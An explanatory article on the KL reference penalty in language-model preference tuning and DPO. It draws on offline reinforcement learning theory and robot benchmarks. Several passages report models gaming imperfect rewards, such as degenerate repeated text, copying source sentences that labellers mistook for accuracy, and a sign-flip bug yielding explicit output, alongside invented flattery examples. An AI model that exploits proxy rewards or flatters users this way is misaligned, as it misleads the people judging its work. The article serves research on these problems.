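# Does tying preference tuning to a supervised model protect it or lock in the model's flaws?

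## How preference tuning is tied to a supervised model

The language models behind chatbots learn in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no particular tendency to answer questions well. Developers then train it to imitate example answers, and finally adjust it using judgements about which of two answers is better. This last stage, preference tuning, usually includes a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the one produced by the imitation stage. Developers add the penalty because the judgements are imperfect and training can exploit their errors. But the penalty also makes it harder to remove flaws from the imitation stage, and researchers disagree about how serious that is and what to do about it.

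### From example answers to a reward model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version of the procedure that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. This step, supervised fine-tuning or SFT, used about 13,000 prompts. Its product is the *supervised policy*. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the actions are whole answers.)

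The contractors then ranked alternative answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of these answers came from supervised policies. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from the rankings to give any answer a numerical score.

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two are related, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

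$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean an even split. A lead of one point means that people choose $a$ about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$. Only differences between scores enter, so adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt changes nothing.

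In the final stage, a copy of the supervised model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### The penalty

Maximising the score alone degrades the text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone, and they included samples from a run that only maximised a sentiment classifier's score. The original model had written ordinary prose, but the tuned one produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

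Their remedy, which they took over from earlier work on music and dialogue, was to subtract a penalty for departing from the original language model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did the same a year later with a supervised summariser as the point of reference. For each prompt $x$, training now looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

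The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. The second is the *reference penalty*, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, usually the supervised policy. The *penalty strength*, β, sets how much reward a given departure from the reference policy must add to be worthwhile.

The departure itself is a KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

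To estimate the KL divergence, one samples answers from the tuned model, computes each answer's probability under both models, and averages the logarithm of the tuned model's probability divided by the supervised model's. The result is zero when the two models are identical, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the supervised model flatters the user in half its answers, and the tuned model never does but keeps all its other answers in their old proportions. The divergence is then log 2, or about 0.7 nats. Ziegler and colleagues let their style models drift by 6 or 10 nats, adjusting the penalty weight β during training to hit the target. The divergence rises fairly little when the tuned model gives up answers that the supervised model favours, but it rises a lot when the tuned model often gives answers that the supervised model almost never gives.

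Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The first reason would apply even if the feedback were flawless. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a policy that only maximises reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, however good the second-best is.

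Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty. The reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model, but it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

### What the best policy looks like

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and most of the dispute about the penalty is easier to follow with that solution in view. For a single prompt, write the objective as one sum over answers and take out a factor of $-\beta$:

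$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its own total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns it into a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

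The objective then equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The argument also applies when the answer is not a single piece of text, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

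Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$ and leaves a statement about odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the rewards follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, $e^{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}$ is the odds that a person prefers $a$ to $b$. The tuned odds therefore equal the reference odds times the $1/\beta$ power of the human preference odds.

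In an invented example, the supervised policy is 90 times as likely to give a flattering answer as a candid one, while people prefer the candid answer three to one. At β = 1, the preference divides the odds of flattery by 3, so the optimally tuned model is still 30 times as likely to give the flattering answer, even though the feedback was right. At β = 0.1, the factor is 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000, and the candid answer becomes more than 600 times as likely as the flattering one. The two answers are equally likely at a β of about 0.24.

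Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores a garbled answer two points above a good one, and the supervised policy makes the good answer a million times as likely as the garbled one. At β = 1, the good answer is still about 135,000 times as likely. At β = 0.1, the garbled answer is nearly 500 times as likely as the good one.

Such numbers carry over to real training runs with two caveats. First, the formula contains only the ratio $r/\beta$, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have a variance of one over the original model's samples, but other groups normalise differently, which makes β hard to compare across papers. Second, $\pi^*$ is the policy that a perfect optimiser would reach. On the sentiment task, where they could estimate the optimum, Ziegler and colleagues found that their trained models earned clearly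 less reward than the formula allows at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### The same penalty inside DPO

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on preference pairs directly. It contains no visible penalty term, so it can look as if the tie to the supervised policy has gone. It hasn't, because the method comes from reading the formula for the optimum backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

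$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Any policy can thus be read as the optimal response to some reward, namely β times the log-ratio of its probabilities to the reference's. The awkward quantity $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ by the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and asking for the recorded choices to be as probable as possible yields the DPO loss. Let $h(\pi) = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$ be a policy's log-odds of giving the preferred answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$. The loss for that pair is

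$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(\pi_\theta) - h(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,]\big).$$

The reference policy appears in the second term, so *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit. The expression in square brackets is the log-odds of $y_w$ over $y_l$ in the tuned model minus the same log-odds in the reference. The loss therefore depends only on how far the odds have moved since the supervised stage.

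Rafailov and colleagues show that the weight on each training pair shrinks as the bracket grows. At the start, the tuned model equals the reference, so the bracket is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, however lopsided the supervised model was. Suppose the supervised model flatters 90 to 1 and β = 1. By the time training has brought the odds to even, the weight on the pair correcting the flattery has fallen to about 0.01, so the correction has nearly stopped while the model still flatters half the time. With β = 0.1, the weight at the same point is about 0.39, so the pair continues to correct the model.

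Rafailov and colleagues use the supervised policy as the reference whenever they have it. When they don't, they train a substitute to imitate the preferred answers in the data.

### Wrong feedback and a wrong reference

Training maximises a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the *true reward*, the quality people care about. The two can differ. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define *over-optimisation* as the regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true one. They describe keeping the tuned model within a fixed divergence of a reference model as the consensus recipe against it. Stiennon and colleagues observed over-optimisation in summaries evaluated by human judges. As they optimised harder against an early reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively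 correlated with people's preferences.

In that case the reward model was at fault, but people can also misjudge. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise text, and their labellers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The models were mostly copying, with 71% of their sentences for Reddit and 98% for news taken whole from the source. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A reward model that matched the labellers' judgements more closely would still have rewarded copying. The reference penalty was active throughout but did not prevent this. The odds formula helps explain why, since the original model already copied some of the time and copying more therefore incurred only a small penalty.

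A *supervised flaw* is an undesirable behaviour that the supervised policy already has before it receives preference feedback. Imitation readily produces such flaws. Stiennon and colleagues note that the imitation objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and that it rewards the model for reproducing poor examples as well as good ones. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

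In an early test from 2019, Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries per dataset by hand. The supervised model's summaries were accurate for 8 Reddit posts and 19 news articles. Preference tuning that started from this model raised those counts to 11 and 20, while tuning that started from the plain pretrained model reached 26 and 29 by copying from the source text. The samples are small, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the starting point, but the supervised model's inaccuracy clearly remained after a round of preference tuning.

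Korbak and colleagues read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule, which lets us describe both errors together. The reference is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the new evidence and the tuned model is the posterior. A high probability under the reference therefore counts in an answer's favour, just as a high reward does. This is sometimes appropriate, because people almost never write text like "easily easily easily", and the reference's tiny probability for such text is good evidence that it is bad. But an answer can also be probable because the example writers shared a bad habit, or improbable because few of them were skilled enough to write it.

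An accident at OpenAI shows that staying near the reference model can preserve fluency without protecting content. During one of the 2019 runs, a bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so overnight the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English, whatever the prompt.

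Defenders and critics of the penalty disagree about when the supervised policy's evidence about what is good is worth keeping. Defenders appeal to coverage (how well the preference data represent the answers a tuned model would give) and to pessimism (marking down answers that the data cover poorly). Critics reply that it should be enough for the tuned model to stay among answers the supervised policy gives with more than negligible probability, a support constraint, without also copying how often it gives them.

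## The case that the penalty protects against wrong feedback

The main argument for the penalty comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from a fixed record of past actions and their results, without trying any itself. This setting matters when trial and error could harm people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials and online education as examples. Researchers call the policy that produced the record the *behaviour policy*. A learner that imitates this policy will do about as well as it did, but to do better, the learner has to judge actions that the policy rarely or never took. Mistakes about those actions do more damage than one might expect.

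### Why untried actions look good

Many methods learn the *value* of each action, which is the total reward to expect after taking it. Suppose the record shows action $a$ in situation $s$, then a reward $r$ and a new situation $s'$. The learner moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the action the learner itself would take next, and $\gamma$, a number just below one, discounts later rewards. The record may contain nothing like that next action. In that case $Q(s', \pi(s'))$ is only a guess, which a neural network has extrapolated from other actions, and the update passes the guess back to earlier situations. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*.

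They measured its effects on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling. In one experiment, two copies of a standard algorithm learned for a million steps from the same growing record, but only one copy chose the actions it recorded. The other copy did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the record held a million steps by a trained expert. The learner soon switched to actions the expert hadn't taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar result for Atari games, where standard learners performed worse than the policy that had collected their data.

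A learner that takes the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overrated, even if its extrapolation errors are not optimistic on average. Suppose a learner has one familiar action, truly worth 1, whose value it knows to within about 0.01. It also has 1,000 untried actions, all truly worth 0, and its estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those 1,000 estimates is about 3.24 on average, so the learner almost always drops the familiar action for a worthless one. More untried actions make the problem worse, raising the average highest estimate from about 1.5 with 10 actions to 4.9 with a million.

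A learner that could act would try the overrated action, receive nothing and lower its estimate. With a fixed record, the error stays.

### Pessimism and coverage

*Pessimism* means judging each option by the lowest value consistent with the data. In the example, the learner could subtract four standard errors from every estimate. The best-looking untried action would then drop from 3.24 to −0.76, and the familiar one only from 1 to 0.96, so the learner would choose the familiar one.

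Jiang and Xie give a short proof that this works in general. Let $R(a)$ be the true value of action $a$, and $L(a)$ a lower bound that holds for every action. The learner picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest lower bound. For any other action $a$,

$$R(\hat a) \ge L(\hat a) \ge L(a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad R(a) - R(\hat a) \le R(a) - L(a).$$

The learner's loss from not choosing $a$ is therefore at most the uncertainty about $a$. As long as the bounds hold, it doesn't matter how badly the learner misjudges everything else. Without pessimism, one large overestimate anywhere can ruin the result. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) extends the argument to a class of multi-step problems and proves that a pessimistic learner does nearly as well on them as any method could with the same data, even if the data leave large gaps.

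The uncertainty about a policy depends on its coverage. For language models, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage with the coefficient

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The coefficient $C^{\pi}$ is the average, over the candidate policy's own answers, of how many times more likely the candidate is to give each answer than the reference is. The reference has a coefficient of 1. A policy that drops half of the reference's answers, measured by probability, and doubles the probability of each of the others has a coefficient of 2. A policy that always gives an answer the reference gives once in a million times has a coefficient of a million. In typical guarantees, the error bound is proportional to $\sqrt{C^{\pi}/n}$ for $n$ recorded examples, so a policy with a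 coefficient of 100 needs 100 times as many examples as the reference for the same bound.

Pessimistic learners can have *single-policy* guarantees, which means the result will be nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly. Ordinary maximisation generally has only *all-policy* guarantees, in which the error depends on the worst-covered policy that the learner might have picked. Jiang and Xie illustrate how severe this condition is with a task in which every sequence of choices leads somewhere different. Thirty two-way choices produce more than a billion sequences. However the data are collected, at least one sequence will make up no more than a billionth of them, and the policy that follows it will have a coefficient of at least a billion. Writing an answer is a task of this kind, with thousands of possible word pieces at each step.

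A single-policy guarantee also protects what a developer already has. Huang and colleagues point out that the result can never be much worse than the reference, because the data always cover the reference well. Jiang and Xie describe a stricter version, in which the learner maximises its worst-case improvement over the reference. Keeping the reference yields an improvement of zero under every hypothesis that fits the data, so the largest achievable worst-case improvement is at least zero. If the truth is among those hypotheses, the learned policy cannot be worse than the reference. The same guarantee holds for a reference full of flaws, but it is attractive to a developer with a decent supervised model, since preference tuning might then fail to help but would do little harm.

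Trustworthy lower bounds are hard to compute for neural networks. Jiang and Xie write that in practice people often penalise departures from the behaviour policy instead, commonly with a penalty based on the KL divergence. The earlier example shows how such a penalty can have the same effect as pessimism. Suppose the reference chooses the familiar action 99.9% of the time and each untried action once in a million. Moving all the probability to the best-looking untried action would raise the estimated reward by 2.24 but incur a penalty of about 13.8β, because the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. The optimally tuned policy still favours the familiar action at any β above about 0.16.

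### Learning from rewards that are wrong everywhere

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the feedback is right on average wherever there is data. If raters consistently prefer flattery, the data contain plenty of flattering answers, all with scores that are too high, and a confidence interval would not reveal the error. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied an even harsher case in which they replaced the recorded rewards altogether.

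Their data came from simulated robots. They set every reward to zero, drew rewards at random between 0 and 1, or reversed the sign of the true reward. They then trained five offline algorithms on these data, in about 16,000 runs. The table gives scores for ATAC, one of the two provably pessimistic algorithms in the main experiments, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-expert" data add an expert's runs, and "medium-replay" data come from many different policies.

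| Data | Policy in the data | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium Hopper data, ATAC with wrong rewards scored about twice as high as the policy that had collected the data, and higher than ATAC with the true reward. This is because a run ends when Hopper falls, and the longer runs in these data are also the better ones. The researchers removed the moments of falling from the data with wrong rewards, so a learner that avoids unfamiliar situations has to stay upright. They call this tendency a "survival instinct". Even with the reversed reward, which penalises staying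 up and moving forward, the robot stayed up for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the data. When the researchers also removed the falls from the data with the true reward, ATAC scored 88.1, so the wrong rewards did no harm even in a like-for-like comparison.

Half-cheetah is a running robot whose recorded runs all last 1,000 steps. Scores in the medium-expert data range from near 0 to near 100, so a learner can stay within the data and still run badly. Only the reward distinguishes good runs from bad ones, and with wrong rewards ATAC did worse than plain imitation. The results also depend on the algorithm. On medium data from a two-legged walking robot, CQL, a popular method, scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones.

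Li and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently pessimistic learner succeeds if either the rewards are right or staying within the data is enough. But for each dataset and kind of reward, they chose the degree of pessimism by measuring true performance in trial runs. On the medium Hopper data, the chosen setting differed a hundredfold between the zero and the reversed reward. Someone who had only the wrong rewards could not have made that choice. The experiments therefore show that a suitable degree of pessimism often exists, but they don't provide a way to find it.

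Both critics and defenders of the penalty can cite the last row of the table. ATAC learned to run forward at expert level from a reward that favoured running backward. If a user wanted the robot to run backward, that reward would be correct, but the learner would still ignore it. Insensitivity to feedback is therefore useful only when the behaviour in the data is better than the behaviour the feedback rewards. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, warning that offline learning can pick up social biases from its data and that relabelling the data with a different reward does not easily correct them. They also argue that more varied data, which researchers usually welcome, make a learner more sensitive to the reward, whether the reward is good or bad.

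### From robots to language models

Huang and colleagues apply the theory to preference tuning by treating the prompt as the situation, the whole answer as the action, and the supervised policy as the behaviour policy. The last choice is reasonable when the answers people compare come from the supervised policy, as they mostly did for OpenAI's InstructGPT. On this view, over-optimisation happens because the tuned model drifts towards answers unlike those in the comparisons, where the reward model is inaccurate.

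The reference penalty is largest where the reward model has the least evidence. Suppose people compare two answers to each of 33,000 prompts, about the number behind InstructGPT's reward model. If the supervised policy gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, about 660 of the 66,000 answers will be of that kind. If it gives that kind of answer once in a million times, there will most likely be none, and any score the reward model gives one is an extrapolation. The penalty for always giving the 1% kind is 4.6β, and for the one-in-a-million kind it is 13.8β. The penalty may still not rise steeply enough, and Huang and colleagues prove that a KL penalty is too weak to secure a single-policy guarantee in general.

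### The penalty as doubt about the evidence

Korbak and colleagues justify caution differently, by treating the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence. A smaller β then means more trust in the evidence. At β = 1, a three-to-one preference counts as one observation, while at β = 0.1 it counts as ten independent observations that all agree. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a very weak penalty as treating the feedback as absolute truth, and a strong one as producing only a modest update.

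There is good reason to doubt labellers' judgements. Korbak and colleagues cite early experiments in which labellers agreed with each other on 68% to 72% of comparisons and with researchers on 63% to 77%, while guessing would produce 50% agreement. If such judgements were the only grounds for changing the model, counting each one ten times would be hard to defend.

The Bayesian case for the penalty, however, is only as strong as the doubts about the feedback. Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading mainly to explain why tuned models keep their variety, and they take the reward model as given. The formula also applies the same β to every answer. A full Bayesian treatment would give the reward model less weight on answers unlike those it was trained on, whereas here unfamiliar answers are at a disadvantage only because their prior probability is low. When the evidence is certain, the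 prior should not protect a flaw at all. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The right update sets the probability of every answer with a curse to zero and rescales the others, however much the original model cursed.

### Where the analogy is weak

An offline learner gets no feedback on untried actions. Preference tuning with a reward model is less restricted, because the model in training writes new answers and the reward model scores each one. Each whole answer also receives a single score, so an error about one situation can't spread to earlier ones through a chain of guesses, as it did with Hopper. The danger for language models is therefore probably smaller than Hopper's collapse suggests.

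But the score of an unfamiliar answer is still extrapolated from a fixed set of human judgements. Sampling more answers doesn't correct that score, and it gives training more chances to find an overrated answer, just as the highest estimate in the invented case grew with the number of untried actions. Huang and colleagues note that collecting new human or AI feedback during training does reduce over-optimisation, though they consider this too costly for many settings. A developer who can afford it has less reason to stay near the original supervised policy, since the feedback covers the tuned model's own answers.

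The analogy also requires the supervised model to resemble whatever produced the compared answers. If those answers came from other models, a policy can stay close to the supervised model and still produce answers unlike any the reward model was trained on.

Finally, the reward model may correctly score answers that the supervised policy rarely gives. In the invented case, the errors on different actions were independent. A real reward model generalises, and after thousands of comparisons in which people preferred the more accurate answer, it may well score an unusually accurate one correctly. Jiang and Xie discuss measures of coverage that account for this generalisation by considering what kind of function the learner fits to the data. By those measures, a policy can be well covered even when the ratio of its probabilities to the reference's is enormous. The reference penalty depends only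 on that ratio, so it is the same for two equally rare answers even if the reward model scores one correctly and overrates the other.

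## The case that the penalty locks in supervised flaws

Recorded data often contain a good action that the behaviour policy rarely took. The learner can estimate that action's value from recorded outcomes, but a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy still discourages it from taking the action every time. Critics therefore object to making the learner match how often a mediocre policy chose each action, even when the data include the outcomes of those actions.

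### Copying proportions or staying within the support

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, set out the distinction for offline reinforcement learning. Under a *distribution constraint*, the learned policy must choose actions about as often as the behaviour policy did. Under a *support constraint*, it may choose freely among all actions that the behaviour policy took often enough. If $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy and ε a small threshold, the support constraint is

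$$\pi(a \mid s) = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \pi_b(a \mid s) < \varepsilon,$$

with no other restriction. Suppose the behaviour policy acts almost at random. Its data cover every action well, which is excellent for learning, but a learner that has to match its proportions will also act almost at random.

Kumar and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

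$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\,C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta \;+\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\right].$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies the learner may use, and $\bar\delta$ is the typical error in one update of the value estimates. $C(\Pi)$ measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the recorded situations, and $\alpha(\Pi)$ is the value lost because the best policy may lie outside $\Pi$. If the learner may use only the behaviour policy, $C$ is 1, its lowest value, but $\alpha$ can be large. Permitting more policies raises $C$ and lowers $\alpha$. Under a support constraint, ε controls this trade-off.

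A small grid illustrates the bound. The goal is at the bottom left, but the behaviour policy mostly moves to the bottom right, with a little random exploration. A learner without constraints spreads large errors from unfamiliar cells into familiar ones. A learner that may only evaluate the behaviour policy makes few errors but doesn't find the way to the goal. A constraint between these extremes confines the errors and reduces performance only slightly.

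Later researchers found the support constraint hard to turn into a penalty. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from the rule that every chosen action must have a probability above ε under the behaviour policy. Enforcing this in every situation is impractical, so they penalise the average of $-\log \pi_b(a \mid s)$ over the learner's choices. Likely actions in some situations can then offset a very unlikely action in another. Even inside the support, the penalty is smaller for common actions than for uncommon ones.

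Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show how a penalty can carry a behaviour policy's flaws into the learner. Their grid has only two actions, right and down, and the behaviour policy takes the correct one less often as it nears the goal. A learner with a KL penalty did the same. Wu and colleagues' penalty worked well where the correct action was common, but failed where a wrong action was more common. Gao and colleagues instead use a flat penalty, zero for every action inside the behaviour policy's support and a constant λ for every action outside it.

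Suppose that, in a single choice, the behaviour policy takes a poor action 99% of the time and a good one 1% of the time, and the learner correctly estimates that the good one is worth one point more. The table shows how often the best policy under each penalty takes the good action, assuming the support includes it.

| Penalty strength | KL penalty | Log-probability penalty | Flat penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
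| 1 | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

The flat penalty would give the same results if the estimate were wrong and the 1% action were worse. It protects the learner only from actions outside the support.

Gao and colleagues tested their method on D4RL, a standard collection of benchmarks. Over nine datasets from simulated walking and running robots, it scored a total of 818, compared with 773 for Wu and colleagues' method and 677 for TD3+BC, which adds an imitation penalty to a standard algorithm. On six maze datasets it scored 374, slightly below the 379 of IQL, a method that never evaluates actions outside the data. Once λ was large enough, its exact value hardly mattered. But a developer who adopts this penalty still has to choose the boundary of the support carefully, because in these tests a loose boundary admitted actions with unreliable value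 estimates and a tight one excluded good actions.

### A maze that no single strength solves

A simple reply to the critics is to weaken the penalty. In the table above, a KL penalty with a strength of 0.1 works almost as well as the flat one. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, accept that a well-chosen strength is enough for problems with only one situation. They object that in problems with many situations, the same strength applies to all of them.

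Singh and colleagues give the example of driving. Almost every driver stops at a red light, so a learner should copy them closely. But drivers merge onto a motorway in many ways, some of them timid or dangerous, so a learner should pick out the good ones. The researchers describe records of behaviour that is uniform in some situations and varied in others as *heteroskedastic*, the statistical term for data whose spread varies.

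Their maze reproduces this pattern on a 24-by-16 grid. An agent can move in four directions or stay put, and receives a reward only at the goal. In the narrow halls, the behaviour policy always moves towards the goal, and a wrong move hits a wall. In the wide rooms, the policy is mostly bad. For example, when a room's exit is at the bottom, the policy has an 80% bias towards moving up. Neighbouring cells also look similar, so a value learned in one cell can easily carry over to another where it is wrong.

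Singh and colleagues trained agents with two well-known algorithms that use distribution constraints, AWR and CQL, trying a range of constraint strengths for each. None of the agents reached the goal. When the constraint was strong, the agent copied the bad behaviour in the rooms and made no progress, and when it was weak, the agent hit the walls in the halls.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen with a KL penalty. In a room, suppose the data contain the wrong move 80% of the time and the right move 5%, a ratio of 16 to 1. The right move may be worth only 0.01 more, since an agent that goes the wrong way can turn round. By the odds formula for penalised policies, the right move becomes more likely than the wrong one only if the penalty strength is below 0.01/log 16, or about 0.0036. In a hall, suppose the learner overrates a move into the wall, valuing it 0.1 above the safe move,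 and the network that models the behaviour policy gives the wall move a probability of one in a million. Keeping the safe move more likely requires a strength above 0.1/13.8, or about 0.0072, so no strength meets both conditions. If the learner valued the wall move only 0.04 above the safe move, however, any strength between about 0.0029 and 0.0036 would work. Uneven data make a conflict possible, but whether one occurs depends on the sizes of the errors.

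Singh and colleagues turn the idea into a theorem using a measure called *differential concentrability*:

$$C_{\text{diff}}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{s_1, s_2}\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{D(s_1)}{\mu(s_1)}} - \sqrt{\frac{D(s_2)}{\mu(s_2)}}\right)^2\right].$$

$D(s)$ is the learned policy's divergence from the behaviour policy in situation $s$, and $\mu(s)$ is that situation's share of the data. $s_1$ and $s_2$ are two random situations that the learned policy visits. In the proof, $D(s)$ is the previous section's coverage coefficient $C^{\pi}$, computed for situation $s$ alone, minus one.

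The measure captures how unevenly the policy has to depart from the data. For example, a policy might copy the data in the halls, so that $D = 0$ there, and in the rooms always take an action that appears in the data 5% of the time, so that $D = 1/0.05 - 1 = 19$. If it spends half its time in rooms and the data cover all situations equally, the measure is 9.5 times the number of situations. If the whole maze consisted of rooms, $D$ would be 19 everywhere and the measure would be zero, even though the policy would depart further from the data on average.

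The theorem assumes that a developer first sets a limit on how much worse the learned policy may be than the behaviour policy. When $C_{\text{diff}}$ is large, meeting this safety limit requires a strong penalty. But the greatest possible improvement over the behaviour policy shrinks as the penalty grows, so the learned policy may be hardly any better, even at the best penalty strength. Because the proof uses an upper bound on the harm instead of the actual harm, the theorem limits only the improvement possible with a safety guarantee, and a policy without that guarantee might do better.

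Their remedy, ReDS, modifies CQL. In each update, CQL lowers the value estimate of any action that the learned policy takes more often than the behaviour policy did, and raises the estimate of any action it takes less often. This is counterproductive in the rooms, because the more the learner avoids a common bad move, the more CQL raises that move's estimate. ReDS trains a second policy to find actions that are common in the data but seem poor, and lowers their estimates to cancel the increase. The halls have no such actions, so the ordinary constraint still applies there. ReDS solved the maze 80% of the time.

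The larger tests gave more mixed results. ReDS's advantage over CQL tended to grow as the data became more uneven. When a simulated robot sorted objects into bins using fairly even data, the two methods succeeded 31.4% and 31.2% of the time. In a harder version with much less even data, ReDS succeeded 23.1% of the time and CQL 6.1%. On four new maze datasets for a simulated four-legged robot, ReDS clearly beat CQL on two, tied on one and lost on one. Kumar and colleagues' original support-constraint method scored zero on all four, so a support constraint does not by itself ensure good results. For these datasets, Singh and colleagues took each algorithm's settings from similar benchmark tasks instead of searching for the best strength. Their evidence that no strength works therefore comes mainly from the small maze.

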